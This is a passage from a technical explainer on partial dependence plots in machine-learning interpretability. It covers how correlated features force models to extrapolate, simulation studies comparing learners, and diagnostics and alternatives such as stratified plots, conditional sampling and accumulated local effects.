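An analyst can make the partial dependence well defined again by assuming that a formula such as $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ also holds for input combinations that cannot occur. This assumption may be reasonable if the formula is a physical law, but no data from the process can test it.

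Where cases are rare but possible, $f$ exists but is hard to learn. A learner is trained to reduce its average error over the training cases, so errors at rare points have little effect on training. Kronseder notes that nothing in the training penalises a model for odd predictions outside the data. For instance, a model of the running example could be perfect except where $X_1$ exceeds 1.5 and $X_2$ is negative, where every prediction is 5 too high. Only about 1.4 cases in 100,000 fall in that region, so the flaw adds 0.0004 to the mean squared error. But it raises the partial dependence curve at $x_1 = 2$ by 2.5, doubling the curve's value there.

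Tuning on held-out data would not reveal the flaw either, because a held-out set of 10,000 cases would most likely contain none from that region.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

The clearest way to see what is missing is to give the model two copies of the same feature. Let $X_2$ always equal $X_1$, let both have mean zero, and let the outcome be $X_1$ plus noise. For any number $a$, consider the model

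$$\hat f_a(x_1, x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2 .$$

On every case that can occur, $x_2 = x_1$, so the prediction is $a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_1 = x_1$. All of these models therefore make the same predictions and have the same error on any training or test set. Their partial dependence curves for $X_1$ are

$$\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f_a}(x_1) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = a\,x_1 .$$

The slope is $a$, which can be 1, 0 or $-3$. No amount of data favours one value over another. Statisticians say that the slope is not identified.

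The argument does not depend on exact copies or on linear models. Take any fitted model $\hat f$, and let $q(x_S)$ be the share of rows in the average at $x_S$ that are impossible. Choose any function $h$, and add $h(x_S)/q(x_S)$ to the prediction at every impossible point, leaving the other predictions alone. The new model agrees with the old one on every case that can occur, and wherever $q(x_S)$ is above zero its partial dependence is

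$$\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S) + q(x_S)\cdot\frac{h(x_S)}{q(x_S)} = \mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S) + h(x_S).$$

So, at those values of the feature, a model with exactly the same accuracy can have any curve at all.

If the two features are only nearly identical, the data identify the slope, but very weakly. With a correlation of 0.999, putting all the weight on the wrong feature ($a = 0$) adds only 0.002 to the mean squared error. In a linear regression with 1,000 cases and noise variance 1, the standard error of the slope for $X_1$ is 0.7, compared with a true slope of 1. Reducing that standard error to 0.1 would take 50,000 cases.

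The running example has the same weakness at a correlation of 0.9. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are usually close together, their product is close to the average of their squares. An additive model can therefore do almost without the product term:

$$\hat f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \tfrac12x_2^2 + 0.497\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - 0.094 .$$

This model's mean squared difference from the true function is 0.02, or 0.4% of the true function's variance of 5.11. Its partial dependence curve for $X_1$ is $x_1 + 0.497x_1^2 + 0.90$, which falls until $x_1$ is about $-1$ and then rises. The true curve is a straight line. At $x_1 = 2$ the model's curve is at 4.9 and the true curve is at 2.5. An analyst with plenty of data who tried adding the product term would see that it improves the fit, but with 100 cases and noise of variance 1, a test for the term would usually miss it.

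Where the data do not determine a model's predictions, those predictions depend on the learning algorithm, not on the process that generated the data. In one of Kronseder's simulations, the outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ plus noise, with 500 cases, and $x_2$ was an exact copy of $x_1$. The linear model's curve for $x_1$ had a slope of 2, the joint effect of both copies, while its curve for $x_2$ failed completely, probably because the software dropped the redundant column. The curves for the random forest and the support vector machine did not show the joint effect for either copy, and they covered a narrower range of predictions.

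The same thing happened with the bicycle data, which contain both the temperature and the "feeling temperature". When Kronseder trained a model with only one of them, the curve was much the same for either. When the model had both, each curve was flatter, and neither seemed to reflect how much temperature matters for rentals. This held for a linear model, a support vector machine and a random forest.

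### What models predict away from the data

Since the data do not determine the predictions at these points, the form of the model does.

A decision tree extrapolates with a constant prediction, because its outermost leaves extend indefinitely. Hooker and colleagues work out which training cases determine that prediction when two features are strongly correlated. For example, a point might have a high $X_1$ and a low $X_2$. The rectangular leaf that contains it must also contain training cases, either ones where both features are high or ones where both are low. Which ones it contains depends on the tree's splits, so the trees in a forest give different predictions, and the forest averages them.

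At the point $(2, 0)$ in the running example, the true value is 2. If we treat the data as ending three conditional standard deviations from the mean, which leaves out 0.3% of cases, a tree that uses $x_1 = 2$ with the nearest $X_2$ in the data, about 0.49, predicts 3.1. A tree that uses $x_2 = 0$ with the nearest $X_1$ in the data, about 1.31, predicts 1.3. A forest with equal numbers of both would predict 2.2, which is fairly close only because the two errors partly cancel.

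Linear terms keep the same slope outside the data, which is correct if the relationship is linear. Hooker and colleagues prove that the partial dependence curve of a linear regression has the feature's coefficient as its slope, however strongly the features are correlated. Polynomials and splines also continue the pattern at the edge of the data, which works well if the pattern holds further out but can be badly wrong if it doesn't, as with the additive model above.

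Far from the training data, kernel models return to a baseline. A support vector machine with the common radial kernel predicts a constant plus a weighted sum of similarities to training cases, and these similarities shrink towards zero with distance, leaving only the constant. This tends to compress the curve. When Kronseder gave two features linear effects and a correlation of 0.9, the support vector machine's curves kept their shape but covered a narrower range, while the random forest's curves were not noticeably worse than with independent features.

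The table shows how much extrapolation behavior matters in the running example. The models in the second and third rows are exactly right within three conditional standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of cases, and differ only outside that range. The last row is the additive model from above, whose linear and squared terms continue outside the range.

| Partial dependence at $x_1$ = | $-2$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
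|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | $-1.50$ | $-0.50$ | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Repeats the prediction at the nearest real $X_2$ | $-0.29$ | $-0.51$ | 0.35 | 1.49 | 3.71 |
| Returns to the mean outcome, 1.4 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| Continues linear and squared terms | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 4.89 |

The model that repeats its edge predictions gives a curve that is accurate in the middle but bends upwards at both ends. The model that returns to the mean outcome happens to be right at $x_1 = 2$ but is 2.8 too high at $x_1 = -2$. All three curves would lead an analyst to report a bend in a linear relationship.

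How neural networks extrapolate is harder to summarise. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks, each with 20 hidden units, on data from the same process and found that the networks differed much more from one another away from the data than within it. They suspect the networks behave somewhat like a high-degree polynomial, which swings wildly outside the range it was fitted to. The curve from one network may therefore be too steep or too flat just because of its training sample.

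Refitting would reveal this disagreement and widen the confidence band. But trees extrapolate by repeating their prediction at the edge of the data, so every refit is wrong in the same direction and the band stays narrow.

### Replacing the model with the true function

Hooker and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of averaging over unusual rows from the effect of predicting badly for them. They used ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a linear outcome with very little noise. The coefficients were 1 for the first five features, 0 for the sixth, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the rest. Only the first two features were correlated, with a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. They fitted random forests, neural networks and linear regressions to repeated data sets of 2,000 cases and averaged the results.

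With independent features, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three learners. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranked the first two features above the other three with the same coefficient for the forests and networks, and often above the one with coefficient 1.2. Permutation importance differs from partial dependence, but both rely on predictions for rows in which one feature has been overwritten, so it is a fair test of how the models behave at those points.

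The linear regressions kept the right order. Hooker and Mentch (2019) state in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of the paper, that permutation methods do not exaggerate the importance of correlated features when applied to the true function. The true function has slope 1 in the first feature for every row, so its partial dependence curve has slope 1 whatever the correlation, and the strange rows do not distort it. The distortion comes from the fitted model's predictions at those rows, and it requires both a flexible learner and dependent features.

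The linear regressions did well because the true function was linear, so they extrapolated correctly. In the running example, where the true function isn't linear, the regression's curve was 0.9 too high.

The evidence is less dramatic for partial dependence curves than for importance. In the ten-feature experiment, the forests' average curve for the first feature was less flattened at the ends when the features were correlated than when they were independent. This is limited reassurance, because the two correlated features had equal coefficients. At a point where one is high and the other low, a forest that mixes responses from points where both are high with responses from points where both are low still predicts close to the correct total. The networks' curves varied more from one data set to the next when the features were correlated, and some of their individual curves strayed far from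 the true lines.

A second experiment removed this symmetry. The outcome was the first feature plus a little noise, the second feature had no effect, and the correlation between the features was again 0.9. Hooker and colleagues fitted forests to 200 cases, repeated this 100 times and drew the contours of the average forest. Inside the cloud of data the contours were vertical, as they should be when only the first feature matters. Outside it they were diagonal, so the forest's predictions depended on the irrelevant feature. The individual curves followed the truth reasonably well where there were data but could be very different elsewhere.

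In a variant of the ten-feature experiment, Hooker and colleagues varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 cases. Larger samples eliminated the exaggerated importance when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

### Boosted trees and splines on the same data

In simulations by Heiß and colleagues with the running function and 10,000 rows, the curve for $X_1$ had a bias of about 0.02 for the tuned additive spline model and about 0.41 for tuned XGBoost.

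Heiß and colleagues did not test whether extrapolation caused this gap, but several of their other results support that explanation. Going from 1,250 to 10,000 rows removed only about a quarter of the trees' bias, as one would expect if the errors lie where additional rows rarely fall. The same trees had a bias of only 0.002 for a feature that was independent of the rest and had no effect. When Heiß and colleagues summarised the same XGBoost models with accumulated local effects, a method that stays close to the real cases (explained in the next section), the bias for $X_1$ was about 0.05. The two methods estimate different target curves, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model that was equally poor everywhere would be unlikely to do so much better near the data.

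Some of the 0.41 probably comes from averaging within leaves, which biases trees even when the features are independent.

The spline model extrapolates well here because it includes terms for pairs of features and the true function is a polynomial with a product term, so continuing the pattern at the edge of the data gives nearly the right answer. Splines do not always extrapolate this well. If the true function had levelled off beyond the data, the trees would have done better.

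### When the curves add up to the model

A different kind of test measures how much of a model's behaviour its partial dependence curves convey. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compute the curve for every feature and centre each one at zero. For each held-out case, they add the curves' heights at that case's feature values to the model's mean prediction, then check how closely the sum matches the model's own prediction.

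They prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the curves is the best additive summary of the model, in that no other sum of single-feature functions has a smaller mean squared error. The proof uses the fact that partial dependence equals the conditional mean of the predictions when features are independent. The curves then leave out only interaction, which averages to zero at every value of every single feature, so no single-feature function can recover any of it. Rescaling the curves therefore cannot help. If multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient improves the match on new cases by more than sampling noise would, the features are probably dependent.

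In the running example with independent features, the two partial dependence curves together explain 60% of the true function's variance, and no additive summary does better. When the features have a correlation of 0.9, the curves explain 65%, rescaling them raises this to 96%, and the best additive summary reaches 99.6%. That summary is the earlier additive model with squared terms, and its component for $X_1$ is a parabola. So the curves that best describe the predictions on real cases are quite different from the curves that show what happens when one input changes alone.

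Selbæk and Hammer tested the prediction on synthetic data with 2,000 cases and eight features, with the same correlation between every pair of features. The table gives the relative improvement in explained variance from rescaling the partial dependence curves.

| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
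| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59.0% | 38.0% |

With independent features, the improvement was within 0.4% of zero for every learner except the random forest, which got slightly worse. At a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled curves explained about 89% and 91% of the variance in the predictions of the two tree ensembles, but only 54% for the neural network and 62% for the support vector machine.

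Selbæk and Hammer suggest that extrapolation causes the difference, an explanation they say they did not test. A tree ensemble's predictions away from the data stay within the range of its leaf values, so its curves keep roughly the right scale, whereas the smooth models can return values that are far too high or too low. Rescaling also improves the curve of the true function, whose predictions are correct everywhere, so the improvement alone cannot be evidence of bad extrapolation. The gap between learners trained on the same data is better evidence, though the learners may also have fitted different functions where there is data.

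This result seems to conflict with the simulations of Heiß and colleagues, in which trees did much worse than splines, but the two studies use different comparisons. Selbæk and Hammer compare the curve with the model's own predictions on real cases, while Heiß and colleagues compare it with the true curve. A tree ensemble's curves can add up to something close to its predictions and still differ from the true curves.

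Selbæk and Hammer probably underestimate how much explained variance is lost to extrapolation on ordinary data. They estimate a loss of 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables, which matches their synthetic data with a correlation of 0.30. But on their 13 real data sets, rescaling the partial dependence curves raised the average explained variance from 70% to 81%. Some of that gain could come from correcting noise in the curves or a coarse grid rather than extrapolation.

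Those averages also leave out the worst case. Selbæk and Hammer removed one data set, magic_telescope, because the summed partial dependence curves of a support vector machine with a radial kernel reproduced that model's predictions far worse than its mean prediction would have, and this one result dominated every average that included it. They acknowledge that this removes the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts, and recommend that a study of such failures keep the data set and report each model separately. An analyst with one model and one data set may get such a result without noticing it.

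No type of model is safe in every setting. In another of Kronseder's simulations, a numerical feature was near 1 for one category and near 20 for the other. When she introduced this dependence, the curves of the linear model and the support vector machine hardly changed, but the random forest's curve changed substantially.

### The reply that the curve describes the model

Defenders of partial dependence can answer that none of this makes the curve wrong as a description of the fitted function. If a support vector machine returns odd values for unusual inputs, those are its real outputs, and a summary should include them. This argument for marginal weights, made in the section on choosing a curve, is sound but limited.

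Hooker and colleagues accept extrapolation when the goal is to audit a model. They regard unrealistic combinations of inputs as unavoidable when summarising a known function, and think the application determines whether such a summary is appropriate. They object to using the fitted model's curve to estimate the true function's.

Kronseder's example of a potato farm shows why the distinction is useful. A hand-written model predicts that a potato grows larger with more soil and water, but that the plant dies, with size zero, if one is far out of proportion to the other. Every farmer in the data keeps the two in proportion, so no plant dies. The partial dependence curves for soil and water rise steadily, then bend at larger values. Kronseder counts this as a failure because the effect looks linear in the observed data. But if the rule about dying plants is true, the bend is correct for a farmer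 who plans to add soil without adding water. No learner could have found the rule from these data, since a linear regression would fit every observed potato perfectly and give straight lines.

Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that the curve estimates anything about the process wherever the average depends on extrapolated predictions. They also accept that two models can agree on every case anyone will ever observe and still have different curves, so the curve partly reflects arbitrary features of the algorithm that training did not determine.

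This can be a problem even for an audit. An auditor usually wants to know how a lender's model treats applicants, but at $x_1 = 2$ in the running example, 83% of the rows in the average lie outside the range that contains 95% of real cases. A lender could also exploit this. Using the construction in the proof, it could change the model's predictions for impossible applicants to flatten the curve for a sensitive feature, at every value where the average includes such applicants, without changing any real decision.

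## Checking for extrapolation and staying closer to the data

A fitted model returns a prediction for any row, even one unlike its training data, without warning, so the analyst has to check for extrapolation separately. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and each can miss some extrapolation. If they find a problem, the analyst can narrow the range of the curve or switch to a method that uses more realistic rows, though such a method usually estimates something other than partial dependence.

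### Plotting the feature against its correlates

A good first check is to plot the feature of interest against each of the complementary features most correlated with it. With the feature of interest on the horizontal axis, a vertical line at a grid value shows where the calculation pairs that value with every sampled value of the other feature. If much of the line runs through empty space, the average there depends on extrapolation. Apley and Zhu draw this plot for 200 cases scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$, with both features between 0 and 1. Real cases with $x_1 = 0.3$ have an $x_2$ close to 0.3, but the average at $x_1 = 0.3$ uses values from the full range of $x_2$.

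Choosing which pairs of features to plot by their correlation can miss nonlinear dependence. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) simulates two features as the sine and cosine of a random angle. The features are uncorrelated, yet every case lies on a circle and the middle of the plot is empty. Plots of pairs also miss dependence that involves many features at once. If $X_1$ is the sum of ten independent features with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.32, even though the ten together determine it exactly. One can guard against this by training a model to predict the feature of interest from all the others and measuring how much of that feature's variance the model explains on held-out rows.

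The rescaling test of Selbæk and Hammer from the previous section also checks for dependence and takes only one extra least-squares fit. But its baseline differs between learners. With independent features, rescaling made the match for random forests 1.5% to 4.1% worse, so for a forest even no change in the match may be a sign of dependence.

### Telling real rows from overwritten ones

A classifier can look at all the complementary features together. At each grid value:

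1. Take the rows whose own value of the feature is nearest to the grid value, say the nearest 200. These are the real rows.
2. Draw 200 rows at random from the averaging sample. Their complementary features are the ones that partial dependence combines with the grid value.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the complementary features alone. Leave out the feature of interest, because every overwritten row has the same value of it and the classifier would simply learn that value.
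4. On held-out rows, estimate the probability that the classifier gives a random real row a higher score than a random overwritten one. A value of 0.5 means that it can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can.

In the running example, the best possible classifier scores 0.74 at $x_1 = 0$, 0.83 at $x_1 = 1$ and 0.95 at $x_1 = 2$. With independent features it would score 0.5 everywhere.

A score near 0.5 is reassuring only if the classifier had enough data to learn from, and real rows are scarcest at the ends of the curve, where the problem is worst. A high score doesn't prove that the curve is wrong, because the rows may be unusual only in features the model ignores, or the model may extrapolate correctly.

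Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, compare altered data with real data without training a classifier. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, which adds the average similarity between rows within each data set and subtracts twice the average similarity between rows from different sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. This measure gives one number for the whole data set, whereas a classifier also scores each row, showing which rows are implausible.

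#### The TRIP test

Foote and Krizanc built TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation) to warn users of random forests when permutation importance is unreliable. They add an artificial feature of random numbers to the data before training the forest. Then they shuffle one feature and pass the altered rows down the trees. Each row lands in one leaf per tree, and the training cases in those leaves determine its prediction. The average distance from the row to these training cases measures how far the forest is extrapolating.

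Some distance is normal even for an independent feature, so the test compares the distances with those from shuffling the artificial feature, which is independent of everything by construction. If shuffling the real feature causes no extrapolation, the two distances for a row are interchangeable. The test randomly swaps them within rows many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average difference is more extreme than the observed one.

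With 500 cases and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for those two were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also flagged the sine and cosine features. At a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the test would rarely have flagged the correlated features, but the shuffled features' importance was only slightly inflated.

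Shuffling combines each row with a value drawn from the feature's distribution. Partial dependence creates the same kind of rows if its grid consists of observed values, so a small p-value is a warning about the curve as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is affected. The test also needs the leaves of a tree model. It loses power as the number of features grows, because all distances become similar in high dimensions. In simulations with at most 150 cases, Foote and Krizanc found that the p-values of dependent features rose well before the number of features reached the thousands common in genetics. They recommend combining features into a few groups first.

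### Marking where the data support the curve

Software often draws small ticks along the axis to show where the cases are. The ticks reveal gaps in the feature of interest, but not in its combinations with other features. In a large sample from the running example, the ticks near $x_1 = 2$ look reassuring, but almost none of the cases there has a negative $X_2$.

A better mark uses the share of averaged rows that resemble real cases near the grid value. In the running example, a row again counts as resembling real cases if its $X_2$ lies in the range that holds 95% of cases with that $X_1$. The share is then above one half only for $X_1$ between about $-0.78$ and 0.78, which covers 56% of the cases. With many complementary features, the analyst can use the classifier's score instead of a range, but the mark is then only as reliable as the classifier. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary,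 since a model that extrapolates badly can distort the average even when far fewer than half of the rows are unrealistic.

### Comparing models with similar accuracy

If several types of model predict equally well on held-out data but their curves differ, the data probably don't determine the curve. Grömping shows how wrong a model can be even when it predicts accurately. She fitted four models to 2,000 cases simulated from her linear process with an interaction, then compared them with the true function over a rectangular grid that included the corners with no data. The table gives the results for a correlation of $-0.9$.

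| Model | Variance explained on the data | Mean squared error over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with the product term | 96.2% | 0.04 |
| Linear regression without the product term | 94.4% | 29 |
| Forest that tries one random feature at each split | 95.3% | 336 |
| Forest that tries both features at each split | 95.3% | 133 |

The two forests explain the same share of the variance, yet one is two and a half times as wrong over the grid.

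Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Outside the data, two tree ensembles both repeat the predictions they make at its edge, so they can agree on a bend that isn't there. A better check is to compare a tree model with one that extrapolates differently, such as splines or a linear model with a few interactions. Disagreement between the curves doesn't show which is right, and the models may also differ where there is plenty of data.

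#### Individual curves that diverge only in sparse regions

The last check is to plot the individual curves and mark each row's actual feature value and prediction with a point. Grömping recommends these points because they show which part of each curve the data support. In the first of her two forests, the points lie on short rising stretches of the curves, and the curves fall elsewhere. At each feature value, the partial dependence curve averages a few rising stretches with a larger number of falling ones, so it is almost flat, while the true curve rises by 0.5 per unit.

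Individual curves that run parallel near their points and spread apart further away suggest extrapolation. If the curves have different slopes at the points themselves, there is probably a real interaction. In the running example, the slopes of the true individual curves differ everywhere. The check can't detect an extrapolation error that all the rows share. For example, the additive model with squared terms from the previous section has parallel individual curves, but its partial dependence curve is 2.4 too high at $x_1 = 2$.

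One sign of extrapolation, visible on the same plot, is a partial dependence curve that goes outside the range of the model's predictions for real cases. Molnar and colleagues simulate two features whose sum never exceeds 1 and use a model that predicts $e^{x_1 + x_2}$. No real case can have a prediction above 2.72, yet the partial dependence curve reaches 3.6 at $x_1 = 1$.

### Trimming the grid

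The simplest response to a bad result is to draw the curve only where the data support it. The trimmed curve still estimates partial dependence and needs no extra predictions, but trimming removes only the worst grid values and doesn't change the rows averaged at the others. In the running example, scikit-learn's default range ends at $x_1 = \pm 1.64$, where only about a quarter of the averaged rows resemble real cases.

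Whether trimming is enough depends on how the model extrapolates. The previous section compared two models that are exactly right near the data. The model that repeats its edge predictions has a curve within 0.15 of the truth between $-1$ and 1, so trimming to that range solves most of the problem. The curve for the model that returns to the mean outcome is still 0.9 too high at $x_1 = -1$.

Keeping the whole grid but dropping the implausible rows at each value changes the target, as Grömping points out, and moves the curve towards the conditional mean curve. If we keep only the 17% of rows that resemble real cases at $x_1 = 2$, the average of the true function rises from 2.5 to 6.0, not far from the conditional mean of 7.3.

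### Averaging within subgroups

Molnar and colleagues instead divide the cases into groups in which the feature of interest is nearly independent of the others:

1. Train a decision tree to predict the feature of interest from the complementary features.
2. Treat each leaf as a group. They require at least 30 cases per leaf, and a limit on the depth keeps the groups easy to describe.
3. Compute an ordinary partial dependence curve within each group, using only its own rows.
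4. Draw each curve only over the range of the feature that occurs in its group.

The target is a set of curves, each showing how the average prediction for one group changes with the feature. Computing them takes the same number of predictions as a single curve, because each row belongs to one group, but the tree must also be fitted. The curves are also noisier. If the features are independent, a group's curve has the same expected value as the ordinary curve but $n/n_k$ times the variance, where $n_k$ is the number of rows in the group.

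If we divide the data in the running example into quarters by $X_2$, the true curves for the four groups are lines with slopes of about $-0.27$, 0.68, 1.32 and 2.27. The ordinary partial dependence slope is their mean, 1, which hides that predictions fall as $X_1$ increases in the lowest quarter.

The groups reduce extrapolation but don't remove it. The correlation between the features drops from 0.9 to 0.37 within the two middle quarters, but only to 0.71 within the outer quarters. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that when the relationship is linear, any discrete grouping leaves some dependence unless each group shrinks to a single case. More groups would bring the rows closer to real cases but make the plot harder to read.

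They advise against merging the group curves into a single conditional curve. In one of their simulations, the outcome depends only on $X_1$, but $X_2$ has a correlation of about 0.72 with $X_1$. The conditional curve for $X_2$ rises, which falsely suggests that the outcome depends on $X_2$. The four group curves are flat but lie at different heights, so a reader can see that $X_2$ has no effect of its own and that cases with a higher $X_2$ tend to have higher predictions.

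Grömping's stratified partial dependence plot is a simpler version in which the analyst divides the cases by quantiles of one feature that is strongly correlated with the feature of interest. Grömping applied it to 392 car models, with fuel economy as the outcome, engine displacement as the feature of interest and horsepower as the grouping feature. Displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Predicted fuel economy falls steeply with displacement among the least powerful fifth of cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. Grouping by one feature can also reduce extrapolation in others, since displacement, horsepower, weight and the number of cylinders all rise together.

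### Sampling from the conditional distribution

Another way to avoid implausible rows is to draw the complementary features from their conditional distribution given $x_S$, then average the model's predictions for the resulting rows. This estimates the conditional mean of the predictions rather than partial dependence, so the analyst has to choose between the two curves first. The conditional distribution has to come from another model, whose errors affect the curve.

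Borgonovo and colleagues give a recipe for the closely related task of drawing one feature given all the others:

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale by matching its quantiles with those of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the chosen feature from the others on this scale.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

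The conversion keeps every new value within the observed range. Without it, shuffling the errors for two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95 put some points outside that range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the converted features is that of a normal distribution.

For the conditional curve, the analyst instead regresses the complementary features on the feature of interest, and should shuffle whole rows of errors to preserve the dependence among the complementary features. In the running example, adding shuffled errors to $0.9x_1$ gives $X_2$ values around 1.8 at $x_1 = 2$, and averaging the true function over them gives 7.3. An analyst with enough data can skip the sampling and average the model's predictions for real rows near each grid value, as Apley and Zhu describe.

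A feature's conditional curve also includes the effects of every feature correlated with it. In an example from Molnar and colleagues, a linear model has coefficients of 1 on $X_1$ and $-0.1$ on $X_2$, and the two features have a correlation of 0.978. The conditional curve for $X_2$ has a slope of $+0.88$.

### Refitting without the feature

One can also delete the feature of interest, retrain the model and measure how much the prediction error grows. The new model uses only real rows, so no extrapolation occurs. This gives a single number for the feature's importance but doesn't show the shape of its effect. Molnar and colleagues say this answers a fundamentally different question from one about a fixed model. The method also requires one additional fit per feature, which Foote and Krizanc consider prohibitive for data with thousands of features.

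The increase in error from leaving out a feature measures what that feature adds to the others. In the running example, a perfect model without $X_1$ has a mean squared error only 0.38 higher than a perfect model with both features, because $X_2$ supplies most of the same information. If the features were independent, the increase would be 2, but the partial dependence curve would be the same line.

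### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu designed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a replacement for partial dependence that requires little extrapolation. Instead of averaging predictions, the method averages small changes in prediction, using only cases near the value in question, and then adds up the changes along the axis. For a smooth function,

$$\mathrm{ALE}_f(x_S) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x_S} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(z, X_C)}{\partial z}\,\Big|\, X_S = z\right] dz \;-\; \text{constant},$$

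where $x_{\min}$ is a value near the lower end of the data and the constant makes the curve average zero over the cases.

In the running example, the rate of change of $f$ in $x_1$ is $1 + x_2$. Among cases with $X_1 = z$, the mean of $X_2$ is $0.9z$, so the average rate is $1 + 0.9z$. Adding this up from 0 to $x_1$ gives

$$\int_0^{x_1}(1 + 0.9z)\,dz = x_1 + 0.45x_1^2 .$$

The average of $x_1^2$ is 1, so the centred ALE curve is $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2 - 0.45$. The table compares the true curves, each measured from its value at $x_1 = 0$.

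| Change from $x_1 = 0$ to | $-2$ | $-1$ | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, $x_1$ | $-2$ | $-1$ | 1 | 2 |
| ALE, $x_1 + 0.45x_1^2$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.55$ | 1.45 | 3.8 |
| Conditional mean, $x_1 + 1.305x_1^2$ | 3.22 | 0.31 | 2.31 | 7.22 |

ALE leaves out the term $x_2^2/2$ because it is the same before and after a small change in $x_1$ and cancels in the difference, so ALE avoids the omitted-variable problem of the conditional mean curve. If the function is additive, ALE and partial dependence have the same shape however correlated the features are.

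The product term doesn't cancel. At $x_1 = 2$ the ALE curve has a slope of 2.8, which is the mean effect of a small change in $X_1$ among cases with $X_1$ near 2. The partial dependence slope of 1 is the mean effect of the same change over all cases. Both slopes are correct, and the 0.45 is not an estimation error. An analyst who wants to know what would happen if everyone's $X_1$ were 2 needs partial dependence, while one who wants the effect of small changes for the cases at each value needs the slope of ALE.

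#### The estimator and its errors

The usual estimate works with intervals instead of derivatives, so it also applies to decision trees:

1. Cut the range of the feature into $K$ intervals with equal numbers of rows.
2. For every row, predict twice, with the feature set to the lower and then the upper edge of the row's own interval. Leave the other features alone.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
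4. Add up the averages from left to right and subtract the mean height of the curve.

In symbols, if interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and contains $n_k$ rows, the curve before centring is

$$\sum_{k \le k(x_S)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \text{ in interval } k}\Big[\hat f\big(z_k, x_C^{(i)}\big) - \hat f\big(z_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where $k(x_S)$ is the interval that contains $x_S$. The calculation takes two predictions per row for any number of intervals. With 10,000 rows that is 20,000 predictions, compared with a million for partial dependence on 100 grid values.

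Grömping uses this saving to approximate partial dependence. Shuffling the feature of interest among the rows removes its correlation with the other features, so the ALE curve of the shuffled data estimates partial dependence. But shuffling also brings back the implausible rows.

Wide intervals cause bias because the rows in an interval are used to represent the whole interval. Suppose we use ten intervals in the running example and the largest $X_1$ in the data is 3. The last interval runs from 1.28 to 3, but its rows have a mean $X_1$ of 1.73, well below the midpoint of 2.14. The estimated rise over the interval is 4.40, while the true rise is 5.03. With 100 intervals, the last one adds an error of only 0.06.

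More intervals mean fewer rows in each. Heiß and colleagues show that, given the number of rows $n_k$ in each interval, the variance of the curve at $x_S$ is the sum of $\sigma_k^2/n_k$ over the intervals up to $x_S$. Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the differences across the rows in interval $k$, which is zero if the feature has no interactions in the model. If the $n$ rows are split equally among $K$ intervals, the variance is $K/n$ times the sum of the $\sigma_k^2$.

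For a smooth function, narrower intervals also make the differences smaller, which offsets the factor $K$. With 500 rows of the running example, the estimated rise in the true function's ALE from 0 to 2 has a standard error of about 0.07 for any fine set of intervals, slightly less than the 0.089 for partial dependence. Trees don't have this advantage, because their predictions change in jumps, and ALE estimates the size of each jump using only the rows in the interval that contains its threshold. With 500 rows and 100 intervals, that is five rows, whereas partial dependence uses all 500.

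#### How ALE did in simulations

Heiß and colleagues compared each curve with its own target, calculated from the true function. With 10,000 rows, the tuned XGBoost curve for $X_1$ had a bias of about 0.054 with ALE and about 0.42 with partial dependence. The mean squared errors with held-out rows were 0.0054 for ALE and 0.18 for partial dependence. Heiß and colleagues calculated the true ALE with the same intervals as the estimates, so the ALE figures leave out the bias from binning.

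With 1,250 rows, ALE was more sensitive than partial dependence to the size of the averaging sample. Averaging over 250 held-out rows instead of all the training rows tripled the variance of the tuned trees' ALE curve, from 0.0088 to 0.0263, but raised the variance of their partial dependence curve by less than a tenth. For the overfitted trees, the ALE variance rose from 0.10 to 0.53, and nearly all of the 0.53 came from the small averaging sample.

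The bias with held-out rows was 0.147, also larger than at 10,000 rows. Heiß and colleagues suspect that empty intervals are the cause, since the estimate is unbiased for the binned curve only if every interval contains at least one row. With 250 rows and 100 intervals, about eight intervals would be empty on average. The advice to use the training rows or cross-validation when data are scarce is therefore more important for ALE than for partial dependence.

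ALE can be less accurate than partial dependence when extrapolation isn't a problem. The features of Friedman's test function are independent, so the two methods have the same target apart from a constant. With 1,250 rows and averaging over held-out data, the tuned trees' curve for $X_1$ had a mean squared error of 0.141 with ALE and 0.042 with partial dependence.

#### Criticisms of ALE

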